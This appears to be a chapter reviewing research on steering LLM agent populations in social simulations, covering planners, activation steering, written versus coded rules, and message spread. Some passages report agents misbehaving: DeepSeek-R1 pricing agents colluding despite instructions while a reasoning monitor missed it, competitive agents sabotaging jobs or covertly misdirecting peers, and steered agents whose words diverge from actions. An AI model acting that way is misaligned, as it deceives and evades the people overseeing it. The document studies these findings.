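Short commands skip the first steps but can still have lasting effects. If a user keeps sending a hungry agent to buy fish, the successful purchases accumulate in short-term memory and may eventually change the "habits" field, which influences later plans. One published profile includes a habit of buying fish from the market when hungry, but the profile doesn't show whether a user's commands caused it.

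### What becomes of a goal

Fan and colleagues ran four controlled tasks away from the public platform to see how much of a plan is carried out. Eighty agents with the full planner received each task as their long-term goal. The program then compared the actions the planner proposed, those the simulator approved and those the agents completed.

| Goal | Plans the simulator changed | Planned actions it kept | Approved actions completed before a correction or new plan |
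|---|---|---|---|
| Make high-tech goods, earn money and stay healthy | 97.1% | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| Build wealth and get an education | 98.1% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Explore many different actions | 90.6% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Make chips as efficiently as possible | 100% | 40.3% | 36.6% |

Chip production has the most direct goal, but its approved plans differ most from what the planner wrote. A chip needs a transistor and a circuit board, which need refined metals and silicon, which need ore, wood and coal. Under the platform's default recipes, making one chip from raw materials means producing 17 separate items and using 616 units of energy. The agents started with 60 units of energy and no money. A plan that just lists "craft chip" will fail, so the simulator has to add the missing steps. The typical approved plan was 5.6 times as long as the planner's original.

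The 40.3% probably understates how much of the planner's intention survived, because the comparison matches whole actions. If the simulator cut "craft Transistor 12" to a smaller number, the original would count as lost. When Fan and colleagues compared only the types of action, such as producing, trading or studying, the simulator had kept 79.8% of them. The 36.6% has a different cause, which is that the simulator checks a plan against current conditions, and prices and supplies may have changed by the time the agent reaches a later step.

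The agents still made chips, averaging 6.1 each over 16 hours. A designer could have used the planner's output to predict fairly well what the agents would eventually produce, but only poorly what they were about to do.

Fan and colleagues also gave the same goals to agents with two simpler planners. One planner could follow only a single branch, and the other had parallel branches but did not break them into intermediate objectives. The choice of planner mattered more for vaguer goals. It made no clear difference for chips, but when the goal was to explore many actions, agents with the full planner tried 66 different actions on average, compared with 42 for those without intermediate objectives.

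The planner can also lead agents to pursue aims that the goal does not mention. When the goal was to make high-tech goods, earn money and stay healthy, agents with the full planner reached an education score of 20.9, against 6.4 and 4.1 with the simpler ones. Fan and colleagues interpret this as far-sighted investment, because education raises productivity, but the extra study brought no clear gain in high-value goods, which averaged about eight per agent under all three planners. When the goal did include education, agents using the planner without intermediate objectives gained more of it than those using the full planner, 158 points against 125. The same goal thus led to different behaviour depending on the planner, so replacing the planner in effect changes the instruction.

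Each of these comparisons uses one batch of 80 agents per planner, and Fan and colleagues did not repeat the batches with new random seeds. Their statistics treat agents as independent, so if agents in a batch affected one another, for example by trading in the same market, the reported intervals are too narrow.

### Do users' messages leave a mark?

The controlled tasks had no users sending messages. For the effect of messages, Fan and colleagues turned to the public platform and measured how much an agent's profile changed from one version to the next. They converted each version into a list of numbers based on the short sequences of letters it contains, and calculated

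distance = 1 − cosine similarity

between consecutive versions. Two identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no letter sequences in common have a distance of 1. The analysis compared periods with and without messages for the same agent, and adjusted for the game day, the length of the period and how far the agent was into its history.

| Messages in the period | Extra distance | 95% confidence interval |
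|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0030 | 0.0011 to 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 to 0.0049 |
| 2–3 | 0.0011 | −0.0010 to 0.0032 |
| 4–7 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 to 0.0059 |
| 8 or more | 0.0084 | 0.0043 to 0.0125 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the estimates for one message and for two or three messages are no longer statistically significant. The others are, but they are tiny. The average similarity between successive profiles was 0.238, so the average distance was about 0.76. Any message at all goes with an increase of about 0.4% of that, and eight or more messages with about 1.1%. Profiles change a great deal whether or not anyone writes to the agent, perhaps partly because they include a diary. (What such change adds up to over months is a question for the study of long runs.)

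The measure also captures how much an agent changes, whether or not the change follows the user's command. If a user tells an agent to be more patient, the distance rises just as much when the agent's profile becomes more irritable as when it becomes more patient. An agent that was already patient and stayed that way would register as unsteered. Measuring obedience would require comparing each message with what the agent did next.

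It is also uncertain whether the messages caused the extra change. Users choose when to write, and they may write more when something is already happening to their agent, such as a new job or a quarrel. Fan and colleagues call the result an association and suggest experiments with causal interventions as a next step. Sending messages to randomly chosen agents would be one such experiment.

They also take the results by channel as a sign that the design works, because only daily prompts, which they treat as strategic input, had a statistically significant effect. But the estimates don't support a contrast between channels. The estimate for chat (0.0026) is slightly larger than the one for daily prompts (0.0022) and misses significance only because it is less precise.

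### Steering inside the model

Goals, commands and chat all reach the model as text. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also change its answer without changing the prompt. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can alter the answer by changing these numbers while the model is writing it.

In September 2026, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared this approach with ordinary prompting. They are a different group from the AIvilization team. They used one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 40 agents in each condition, and tested three methods:

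- Prompts. The simplest gave the agent a persona, such as someone who slightly likes to take risks. Stronger versions requested step-by-step reasoning, supplied six worked examples, or did both.
- Feature steering. A second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder translates the activations h into a code z, in which most entries are zero and each entry stands for a feature that people can read, such as "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". The researcher raises entry i by an amount α, so that z′ = z + α·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The autoencoder then turns z′ back into activations, and the model continues from there.
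- Probe directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels, for instance those from risky and from safe choices. Its weights define a direction ŵ that runs from "safe" to "risky". The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations: h′ = h + λ·ŵ.

Feature steering needs a large trained autoencoder, but researchers can browse its features for traits they had not thought of (this autoencoder had 65,536). Researchers can train a probe with only a few hundred labelled examples, but they must choose the trait in advance.

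In the first task, a lottery, the agent chose between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize whose size varied. A prize of 100 makes the two options equal on average. Unsteered agents were mildly cautious, switching to the gamble at about 125. A persona described as "barely" risk-taking didn't change this, while agents with a "slightly" risk-taking one switched at only 20 to 25. Feature steering moved the switching point more smoothly, to about 75 tokens at a moderate setting and 65–70 at a stronger one. The probe was the most precise method. By searching for the right λ, the researchers could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

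Worked examples did not change the agents' choices in the lottery, even when all six showed someone gambling. Step-by-step reasoning made the agents more cautious. These tests used a different technical set-up, in which the unsteered agents switched near 100 tokens instead of 125, so comparing each method with its own baseline is safer than comparing it with the other methods.

Some of the "risk-taking" is an odd model of human behaviour. An agent that gives up a certain 50 tokens to gamble for 20 ends up with less even if it wins, so a taste for risk can't explain the choice. The persona, and the probe at its lowest settings, seem to have made the agents pick whichever option was called "risky". Precise control of the switching point in that range is of little use to a researcher who wants to simulate bold investors.

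The test also gave the probe an advantage, because the researchers adjusted λ until the measured behaviour hit the target but did not search through wordings of the persona in the same way. Wordings other than "barely" and "slightly" may produce other levels of the behaviour.

The second task was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers the agent part of 100 tokens and both get nothing if the agent refuses. Unsteered agents accepted offers above about 30 tokens, and an altruistic persona lowered this threshold to about 10. In this task, worked examples with reasoning gave graded control. As the share of examples showing acceptance rose from none to all, the lowest acceptable offer fell from about 40 tokens to 10. The probe moved the threshold between 30 and 60. Fan, Murugan and colleagues treat acceptance as altruism, but a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, so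 the result shows control over acceptance but is little evidence of generosity.

The last two tasks required creativity, and five language models scored the answers from 1 to 10. For unusual uses of a brick, requesting step-by-step reasoning raised the average by 1.52 points, while feature steering lowered it by 0.23. For improvements to a stapler, a creative persona with reasoning added 0.59 and feature steering added 0.45. Raising the probe's target from 3 to 9 raised brick scores from about 4.0 to about 8.2. However, GPT-5 alone scored these answers and had also supplied the labels that trained the probe, so the probe may only have learned which answers GPT-5 rates highly.

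Steering features inside the model was clearly better than prompting only for risk. For the creative tasks, a good prompt did at least as well and used far fewer resources.

Steering can also change what an agent says more than what it does. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B, along directions for altruism and forgiveness. In the Dictator Game, where the agent decides how much of $100 to give away, steering toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Steering away from altruism was unreliable, and at strong settings it increased the amounts that the agent offered. The forgiveness direction was tested in a game about trusting a partner who had earlier betrayed the agent. Stronger steering produced more talk of second chances, which a language-model judge rated as more forgiving, but the agent entrusted the partner with less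 money. It explained that small sums were a careful way to rebuild confidence.

*MetaSteer* (2026) reports more encouraging results from applying one fixed intervention to the Dictator and Ultimatum Games and to 1,210 branching social scenarios. Better steering of text went together with more controllable agents. Sun and Zhang's result is still a reason for caution about any measure of steering based on what agents write, including the roles that GPT-4o inferred from subgoals in Project Sid and the profile distances in AIvilization.

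Strong settings also damage the output. Sun and Zhang's agents gave less varied answers, made choices that contradicted their stated reasons and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which uses steering to keep agents in a team to their assigned roles, warns that steering indiscriminately can interfere with behaviour that needs no correction. It points to methods that first check the model's activations and intervene only when necessary.

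In both the September comparison and Sun and Zhang's study, each agent made its choices alone, so neither shows what happens when steered agents respond to one another. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studies this interaction in a simulated market where each agent sets one firm's prices. The DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement, even when their prompts told them not to collude. Each agent may have followed that instruction in the narrow sense of making no deal. The researchers could steer the agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read the reasoning could not detect the difference. They conclude that regulators should certify such agents by the prices they set in test markets, since neither the instructions nor the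 written reasoning reveals how the market will behave.

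## Changing the rules and conditions agents live under

Designers can change how a population behaves without giving the agents new goals. They can pass a law, hand out money, raise the price of an action or cut the links between agents. Each agent then responds in its own way, without needing to know what outcome the designer wants.

The simulation's code enforces some of these rules, so an agent with no money can't buy bread, whatever the model writes. Other rules are only text in the agents' prompts, so agents pay a 20% tax only if the model's replies have them pay it. A designer can study how agents adapt to a coded rule without checking that they comply, but first has to find out whether they follow a written one.

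### A tax that agents could refuse

Altera tested a written tax rule in *Project Sid*. Each run had 29 agents: 25 taxpayers with their own jobs and traits, three influencers who campaigned for or against taxes, and an election manager in a remote spot. A constitution set the tax at 20% of the items in an agent's inventory. Every two minutes, the agents received a signal to pay and had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest. Altera left out police because agents that enforce the law would have been too complex to build, though in several runs a taxpayer who worked as a guard chose to watch over the chests.

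A run lasted 20 minutes, with a vote in the first half:

1. In the first ten minutes, the agents went through five tax seasons at the 20% rate.
2. At minute 5, the model wrote each taxpayer's and influencer's opinion of the constitution, based on the agent's traits, recent notes and conversations.
3. At minute 6, the election manager turned these opinions into a few amendments.
4. At minute 7, the taxpayers voted yes, no or abstain on each amendment.
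5. By minute 8, the votes were in, and GPT-4o rewrote the constitution to include the amendments that had passed.
6. At minute 10, every agent received the new text, and five more tax seasons followed.

Before the constitution changed, taxpayers deposited about 20% of their inventories on average. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the tax rate to 5–10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. Across four runs with each kind of influencer, payments fell after anti-tax campaigns and rose after pro-tax ones.

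The influencers were instructed to want a particular tax rate, but the taxpayers were not. The published persona of Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, calls 20% "incredibly high" and gives 5–10% as the right level, the same range that became law. Thorin and his allies also submitted opinions, and the election manager's prompt asked for amendments that reflected everyone's views, so his figure could have reached the ballot even if he had persuaded nobody. The taxpayers still had to approve it. They also backed higher taxes when the influencers favoured them, so they weren't just voting to keep more of their belongings. However, agreeable agents may approve most of what is on a ballot.

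### What the two controls establish

In the first control, Altera froze the constitution while the influencers campaigned and the agents gave feedback as before. Payments stayed the same. Neither twenty minutes of anti-tax talk nor the passage of time, during which inventories could grow, was enough to make agents pay less. The fall to 9% therefore required a change to the constitution.

The frozen runs don't show that the vote mattered. The same fall might have occurred if a designer had replaced "20%" with "5–10%" at minute 10. Runs with that edit and no campaign would separate the effect of the law from the effect of the democratic process that produced it.

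In the second control, agents could amend the constitution, but Altera reduced their architecture to memory, skill execution and the central decision-making module. Payments then rose after the vote whichever side the influencers took, and this rise remains unexplained. So at least one of the missing modules, which handled social awareness, goals and checks against reality, was needed for payments to follow the influencers' position. The result doesn't show which one, because Altera removed them all together. It also doesn't show where the influence failed. The influencers may have argued poorly, the taxpayers may have ignored them, or the agents may have misapplied the new law.

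The agents' obedience is striking because they gained nothing by paying and risked no penalty by refusing. This is a weakness in a simulation of human taxpayers, since a government that tested a tax on such agents would learn little about evasion. It is more encouraging for anyone who runs a population of AI agents, but only for agents with no strong reason to cheat, since none of the taxpayers had a goal that paying would have kept them from reaching.

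### When the code collects the tax

In *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a simulated city from Tsinghua University, the government also levies a tax, but the code deducts it from each agent's wages. An agent can respond by changing how much it works or spends, but it can't refuse to pay, so the amount collected isn't evidence of obedience.

AIvilization, the public platform whose agents receive goals and commands from users, goes further and checks every action against the rules of its world. Fan and colleagues write this as four tests, each of which equals 1 if the action passes and 0 if it fails. An agent can carry out action u only if

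C_phys(u) = C_inv(u) = C_market(u) = C_access(u) = 1

The tests cover the agent's physical state, the items it holds, the market, and its access to schooling and jobs. If the model generates a plan for an unschooled agent to become a doctor, the platform will block the attempt.

| Rule | What puts it into effect | What the agents can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Project Sid's tax | The agents' compliance | Whether and how much to pay |
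| AgentSociety's income tax | Code | How much to work and spend |
| AgentSociety's account bans | Code, after a language model judges the messages | What to post before a ban |
| AIvilization's job requirements | Code | Whether to study for a job |

The code applies the account bans reliably, but a language model decides which messages count as inflammatory, so the bans are only as accurate as the model's judgement.

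### Basic income and a hurricane

Piao and colleagues tested policies and shocks in their simulated city and compared some results with real events. To test basic income, they gave the agents the demographic profile of Texas residents and ran the economy twice. In one run, every agent received an unconditional $1,000 a month from step 96 onwards. Over the next 24 steps, these agents consumed more than those in the other run and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire.

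Piao and colleagues report that the effects resemble those of a real trial in Texas, but they compare only the direction of the effects, not their size. The trial, which also took place in Illinois, gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, *Does Income Affect Health?*, 2024). Consumption rose, and those who received $1,000 spent $67 more a month on food than the comparison group, according to the news organisation The 19th (2024).

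The result for depression fits less well. Miller and colleagues found large improvements in stress and psychological distress in the first year, but none by the second. Pooled over the whole period, their data rule out even a tiny improvement in mental health, anything above 0.03 standard deviations. If each step in AgentSociety is a month, as the monthly payment suggests, its 24 steps cover two years, and a faithful simulation would have shown the benefit disappearing. Experts surveyed for the trial had also expected larger improvements in several measures of health and access to care than it found. A language model trained on what people write about money and wellbeing may reproduce the same expectation.

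The basic-income trial paid a thousand people scattered over two states, too few to affect prices or wages, whereas AgentSociety paid everyone. A universal payment is the more interesting policy, but the trial can't validate the simulated effects on the wider economy. AgentSociety's economy also has no unemployment or wage bargaining, so it is poorly suited to testing whether people with a basic income would work less.

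The hurricane experiment has the most detailed comparison. It placed 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, with profiles drawn from census data, and sent them weather updates for nine days around Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The language model chose what kind of place an agent would visit, if any, and a formula then picked the exact location, favouring nearby and popular places. Before the storm, 70% to 90% of the agents in an average neighbourhood travelled each day. The share fell to about 30% in the period labelled as landfall and then recovered.

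Piao and colleagues compared the agents' daily trips with movement data from the same days. Both dropped around 30 August and recovered in early September, though the simulated agents differed from real people in how far and how fast they reacted at the peak. The comparison uses normalised trips, so it tests the shape of the curve, not the number of journeys.

The dates weaken the evidence further. The period labelled as landfall, 31 August to 2 September, was the Labor Day weekend, when Dorian was still around the Bahamas. The storm passed the South Carolina coast on 5 September, which the experiment counts as part of the recovery. Some of the real drop may therefore reflect the holiday, so the match is weak evidence that the agents respond to a hurricane as people do. A run without weather updates, and data from an ordinary Labor Day, would help separate the effects of the hurricane from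 those of the holiday.

### Controlling what agents hear

A designer can also change how information flows between agents. In AgentSociety's polarisation experiment, three groups of agents discussed gun control. One group talked freely, a second received persuasive messages only from the side it already supported, and a third received them only from the opposing side.

| What agents heard | Became more polarised | Became more moderate | Switched sides |
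|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 39% | 33% | – |
| Only their own side | 52% | – | – |
| Only the opposing side | – | 89% | 11% |

Piao and colleagues see the second group as an echo chamber and suggest exposure to opposing views as a remedy. They give no real-world figures for comparison. In a separate paper on the same framework, *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), they distinguish three kinds of evidence from human experiments: quantitative measurements, qualitative conclusions and unresolved debates. Agreement with one side of an unresolved debate is only weak evidence that a simulation is accurate.

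The third group's result is also suspicious. In that group, 89% of the agents became more moderate and the other 11% switched sides, so none held or hardened its position after hearing the other side. That would be remarkable among people arguing about guns, but it is expected of models as agreeable as those in Smallville, where Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party. The design also changes two things at once, because the second and third groups received persuasive messages and the free-discussion group did not. A fairer comparison would give the free-discussion group the same number of messages, drawn from both sides.

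Piao and colleagues tested two changes to a network that were meant to contain inflammatory messages. Several hundred agents shared news based on a real case in the Chinese city of Xuzhou, where a woman had been found in chains. Inflammatory versions of the news reached more agents and raised stronger emotions than neutral ones. One intervention suspended accounts that repeatedly shared inflammatory messages, and the other permanently removed the link between two agents whenever such a message passed along it. Suspending accounts was better at both limiting the spread and calming emotions.

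The difference arises partly because cutting a link closes only one of the sender's paths, while suspending an account closes every path through it. This matters most in scale-free networks, where a few accounts have a very large number of connections. Van Duijn and colleagues report that blocking specific influencers was particularly effective in such networks. But suspension is also harsher, and the comparison doesn't measure how much ordinary conversation it cuts off. A platform would want to know how much each rule reduces inflammatory messages for the same loss of harmless ones.

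A newer experiment in the same system was a contest in which six research teams each had one simulated day to persuade 200 agents in Beijing to travel in ways that produce less carbon. Within a budget of 100,000 units, they could talk to a limited number of residents for free, put up posters for 1,000 each, or make citywide announcements for 10,000. Travel rules and prices stayed the same, so any effect depended on the agents choosing differently.

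On the second day, after the campaigns had ended, all six populations expressed stronger environmental norms and produced lower travel emissions than the baseline. The team that relied most on personal moral obligation did best, while one that mainly told agents what others expected of them had only moderate success. Six teams are too few to establish which kind of message works, especially since their campaigns also differed in other ways. Teams whose agents expressed stronger norms also tended to have lower emissions, but two of the ten survey questions asked how the agent would travel, so the survey and the emissions partly measured the same choice.

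### What AIvilization's designers built in

With so many coded rules, a pattern in the results may be something the designers put there. A clear example is AIvilization's public economy, where agents with more education tend to be wealthier. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the agents' ranking by education matches their ranking by wealth, is 0.648. This is a strong link, since 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship.

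The designers built in much of the link between education and wealth. The platform restricts jobs to agents with enough accumulated study, and education makes agents more productive. If better jobs pay more and require more study, educated agents should usually end up richer, even if they make fairly ordinary choices. Finding this link therefore shows that the rules work as intended.

The code did not fix which agents would study, for how long, or how large the correlation would be. Those depend on the agents' decisions and on competition for jobs. The relationship may also run in the other direction. Access depends partly on an agent's level of housing, so wealth could help an agent get education and a better job. Running the same economy with every job open to everyone would show how much of the 0.648 correlation comes from the entry requirements. Any substantial correlation that remained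 would have to come from agents' choices and the productivity rule.

In the platform's markets, agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of goods and changes the price after every trade. Fan and colleagues analysed 555,402 market records and found that, as in real markets, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict and large changes tend to come in clusters. Excess kurtosis, the usual measure of such extremes, is 0 for a bell curve and had a median of 137 in this data. No one programmed the agents to produce these patterns, but the pricing program turns any large purchase into a price jump, so some of the extremes may come from its formula rather than from how the agents trade.

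### Charging agents for thinking

Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, changed the price of something that most simulations give away, the agents' own reasoning. Five agents, each running on a different small model, start with a supply of energy. They earn more by answering exam questions, called jobs, which pay 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Each call to the model costs

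C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens the model generates, S is its size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. For 1,000 tokens, a model of size 4 pays 30 units and a model of size 9 pays 45. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting until another donates some. The code applies the charge automatically, but agents are free to follow or ignore the recommendations they give one another before each round.

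Hansen and colleagues ran every version with two goals. Competitive agents had to maximise their own energy, and cooperative agents the group's total energy. They altered one condition at a time and ran each combination five times, for 30 rounds per run. The table gives the competitive result first and the cooperative one second. A collision occurs when several agents choose the same job, and those who answer correctly must split the reward.

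| Condition | Rounds the largest model stayed active | Collisions per run | Share of hard jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.2 / 10.4 | 12.8 / 8.6 | 38% / 36% |
| Same price per token for all | 30 / 30 | 19.2 / 20.0 | 38% / 44% |
| No recommendations | 15.6 / 23.6 | 21.0 / 21.4 | 20% / 23% |
| No memory | 12.6 / 15.4 | little change | 57% / 58% |
| Half as many jobs | 7.2 / 9.8 | 17.2 / 10.0 | 33% / 39% |

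The donations show how much a goal's effect depends on the conditions. Under standard prices, competitive agents never donated. Cooperative agents did, mostly to revive the two largest models, and one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations. The revived models used energy faster than they earned it, so the donations kept them running longer but sometimes left the donors without energy. No cooperative agent earned as much as it spent. When the price per token was the same for every model, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even though the cooperative agents were still instructed to maximise the group's total.

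Setting α to 0 removed the penalty for model size, but it also lowered the energy used per 1,000 tokens to 15 units for every model, half the previous rate for the smallest models and a third of the rate for the largest. All five agents may therefore have survived as much because the rates were lower as because they were equal. Running the simulation with equal rates that keep the previous average would separate the two effects. The larger models still used the most energy at equal rates, so they must have generated more tokens.

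Other changes also had mixed effects. Removing the recommendations made agents coordinate less well and collide more often. But writing the recommendations had used tokens, and the largest model survived about two to three times as long without them. Halving the number of jobs helped two of the small models under the cooperative goal. They went from earning less than they spent to earning about 1.3 times what they spent. Agents used less energy deciding what to do when they had fewer jobs to compare, which may partly explain this improvement, though Hansen and colleagues treat the explanation with caution.

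Another added rule let agents sabotage a job for 10 units, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one agent did this, four times, and only under the competitive goal. Competitive agents more often used their recommendations to steer several others towards the same job while avoiding it themselves, which an operator looking only for open sabotage would have missed.

### Showing agents the state of the population

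In most of these experiments, an agent learns about the population only through what it sees and hears. A designer can also give every agent a summary of the whole, much as an opinion poll does. In *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a method called M²Sim does this for discussions on social networks. Each time step has three parts:

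1. A trained network predicts how opinions are now distributed over the population and assigns an opinion state to each active agent. Its inputs include the previous distribution, the agents' personalities and any outside news, such as an official announcement.
2. A language model receives the agent's own state and personality, the distribution, the news and a short written summary of recent events. It then generates the agent's action, such as a comment.
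3. Another model updates the written summary to include the new actions.

An earlier method, MF-LLM, fed agents only the written summary. Zhang and colleagues show how that can lock in a majority. Let m be the share of the population that holds the majority view. Suppose that agents who read the summary lean towards the majority by an average of η, and that the summary understates the majority by at most ε. Once the outside news stops, the expected share at the next step is at least

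m + η − ε

With a majority of 60%, a lean of 3 percentage points and an error of 1 point, the expected majority after one step is at least 62%. The next summary reports this larger majority, and the process repeats. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that agents lean towards the majority, so how much it matters depends on whether they do. If they do, even an accurate report of public opinion shifts opinion further towards the majority.

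M²Sim matched the opinions people expressed about real events much more closely than MF-LLM did. The gap was measured with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. In long simulations, it was 0.31 for M²Sim and 1.25 for MF-LLM. For events in which public opinion reversed, it was 0.54 for M²Sim and 1.64 for MF-LLM. M²Sim also stayed stable for up to 40,000 interactions, compared with about 300 for MF-LLM.

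These gains make the simulation more realistic, but they somewhat weaken the case that its behaviour is emergent. The network that predicts the opinion distribution learned from the opinion trajectories of real events, and it assigns the agents their states before they act. A reversal in the simulation may therefore come from the network's prediction rather than from the agents' interactions. The scores also do not measure steering. To find out whether the feedback can steer agents, a designer would have to show some populations an altered distribution, such as one that exaggerates support for a minority view, and compare their later opinions with those of populations that saw the true one.

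## How a message spreads from a few agents to many

M²Sim puts the state of the population into every agent's prompt. A designer can instead give a message to a few agents and rely on them to pass it on to the rest in conversation. How well this works depends on how many others each informed agent tells and how much of the meaning remains after each telling.

### The chain and its arithmetic

News passes from one agent to the next in five steps:

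1. An agent that knows the news meets one that doesn't.
2. The program retrieves the news from the first agent's memory, and the model mentions it.
3. The program stores what the listener heard.
4. Later, when the news is relevant, the program retrieves it for the listener's prompt.
5. The listener acts on the news or passes it on.

If any step fails, the message stops spreading along that path. The Smallville party lost half of its possible guests in the first two steps.

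Let R be the average number of new agents that each informed agent tells. Suppose, for illustration, that each informed agent meets ten others and tells the news to 30% of them. At first nobody else has heard it, so R is 3. Once half the population knows, half of the agents told have already heard the news, and R falls to 1.5. When two-thirds know, R is 1, and after that each round of telling informs fewer agents than the last.

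If R starts below 1, the news dies out early. With an R of 0.8, one seeded agent leads to an average of five informed agents, including itself, however large the population is. A designer could plant the news in more agents, arrange more meetings or give agents a reason to bring it up.

R must be measured early in a run, because its average over a whole run is always below 1. Each informed agent counts as newly told only once, and the seeded agents don't count as newly told at all. In Smallville, 13 agents ended up knowing about the party and 12 of them had heard about it from others, so the average was 12/13, or 0.92, even though the news had spread well.

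The second quantity is p, the chance that the meaning survives one telling. The chance that it survives h tellings is p^h. If p is 0.9, that is 0.59 after five tellings and 0.35 after ten. If garbled versions spread as readily as accurate ones, the number of newly told agents with the accurate version is multiplied by R × p each round. With an R of 1.5 and a p of 0.6, this factor is 0.9, so the accurate version dies out while the topic keeps spreading, and a designer who counts only how many agents have heard about the topic would miss the loss.

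This arithmetic leaves out a lot. An average R doesn't distinguish a café owner who meets everyone from a painter who stays home. The formula for p assumes that a message is either intact or lost, that every telling carries the same risk of losing it, and that no agent hears the news again from a better source.

### Twenty priests in Meadowbrook

In *Project Sid*, Altera tracked the spread of a planted religion through a Minecraft world of 500 agents. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Twenty agents in one town, Meadowbrook, were priests of Pastafarianism, a real parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their personas made them determined to convert others and good at linking the faith to a listener's interests. The other agents had randomly generated personas, such as a laid-back villager who avoids work.

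Altera measured conversion by searching agents' speech for keywords. Any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect one. Both groups were still growing after two hours. The religion also spread over a larger area as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

Using a word is weak evidence of belief. An agent that asked others to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one planning a spaghetti dinner would count as an indirect one. The total also can't fall, because *Project Sid* lets agents move from unconverted to indirect to direct convert but never back. An agent that mentioned the monster once and then forgot it would still count as a convert at the end. The rising curve therefore shows that the topic kept reaching new agents, but not that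 any agent kept believing.

It also doesn't show that R was above 1. Twenty priests who keep preaching will keep reaching new agents even if no convert passes the message on. Some converts used the keywords often, and Altera mapped which agents had first exposed others to the keywords, but it doesn't report how many conversions came from converts rather than priests. It analysed only one run and had no comparison run without priests, so we don't know how many agents would have talked about pasta anyway.

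The choice of religion also makes the test easier. Pastafarianism is in the language models' training data, so an agent that receives only the name can fill in the doctrine. A religion invented for the experiment would better test whether the agents can pass on a doctrine.

Altera also looked at ideas that nobody had planted. It used a language model to summarise the agents' goals into topics with keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation", then tracked these topics, which it called memes, over time. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed ecological themes, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. On average, agents in the countryside produced fewer memes than agents in towns. The towns were about 16 times as densely populated at the start, so agents there probably had more chances to talk.

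The designers chose what the religion taught and where it started, but nobody chose pranks for Clearwater. However, the list of spontaneous memes also includes the planted religion. Its first two entries are the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings. The list also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents fixate on a single resource.

The towns may differ only because they started with different agents, not because ideas spread. Each town started with about 33 agents with random personas, so Clearwater may just have had more pranksters. Rerunning the simulation with the same agents in different towns would help show whether the memes followed the agents or developed through conversation.

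### Whether the listener accepts it

Other experiments record whether agents believe what they hear. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations that use language models, reran one in which two agents start with a false news story and the others decide in each round whether to believe it. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33% when that instruction was removed.

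Personas also affect how far a message spreads. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025), a rumour reached fewer agents when their personas were more resistant. A designer can therefore change a message's reach by changing the listeners' personas, without changing the message or the agents who first share it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) examines the separate problem of how long false beliefs last, using agents with private memories and shared records.

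### What retelling removes

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a version of the telephone game, in which a message passes along a line of players, to measure how messages change. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 details they could check for, including the cost of $4.7 million, the 6–3 council vote and a warning that the budget was "likely to increase". They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh call to the model then received only that reply and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains.

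On average, about nine of the 26 details survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. The final texts were about 50 words long.

A single value of p can't produce this pattern. Losing two-thirds of the details in 20 steps implies a p of about 0.95, which would leave almost nothing after 100. The details must differ in how well they survive, so the expected share left after h tellings is the average of their separate survival chances:

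share left = (p₁^h + p₂^h + … + p₂₆^h) / 26

The city's name survived in every chain, so its p was practically 1. The vote count survived in 30% of chains. Hedges, such as "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, so their p was about 0.5. Once the fragile details are gone, mostly durable ones remain, and the text changes little. If instructions change the way news articles do, agents passing on "repair the bridge if the town can afford it" will probably drop the condition long before they stop mentioning the bridge.

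Retelling changed the tone as well. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains from each. On a 10-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started 4.8 points apart and ended 0.6 apart, around a moderate 4.4, as tentative versions became firmer and forceful ones milder.

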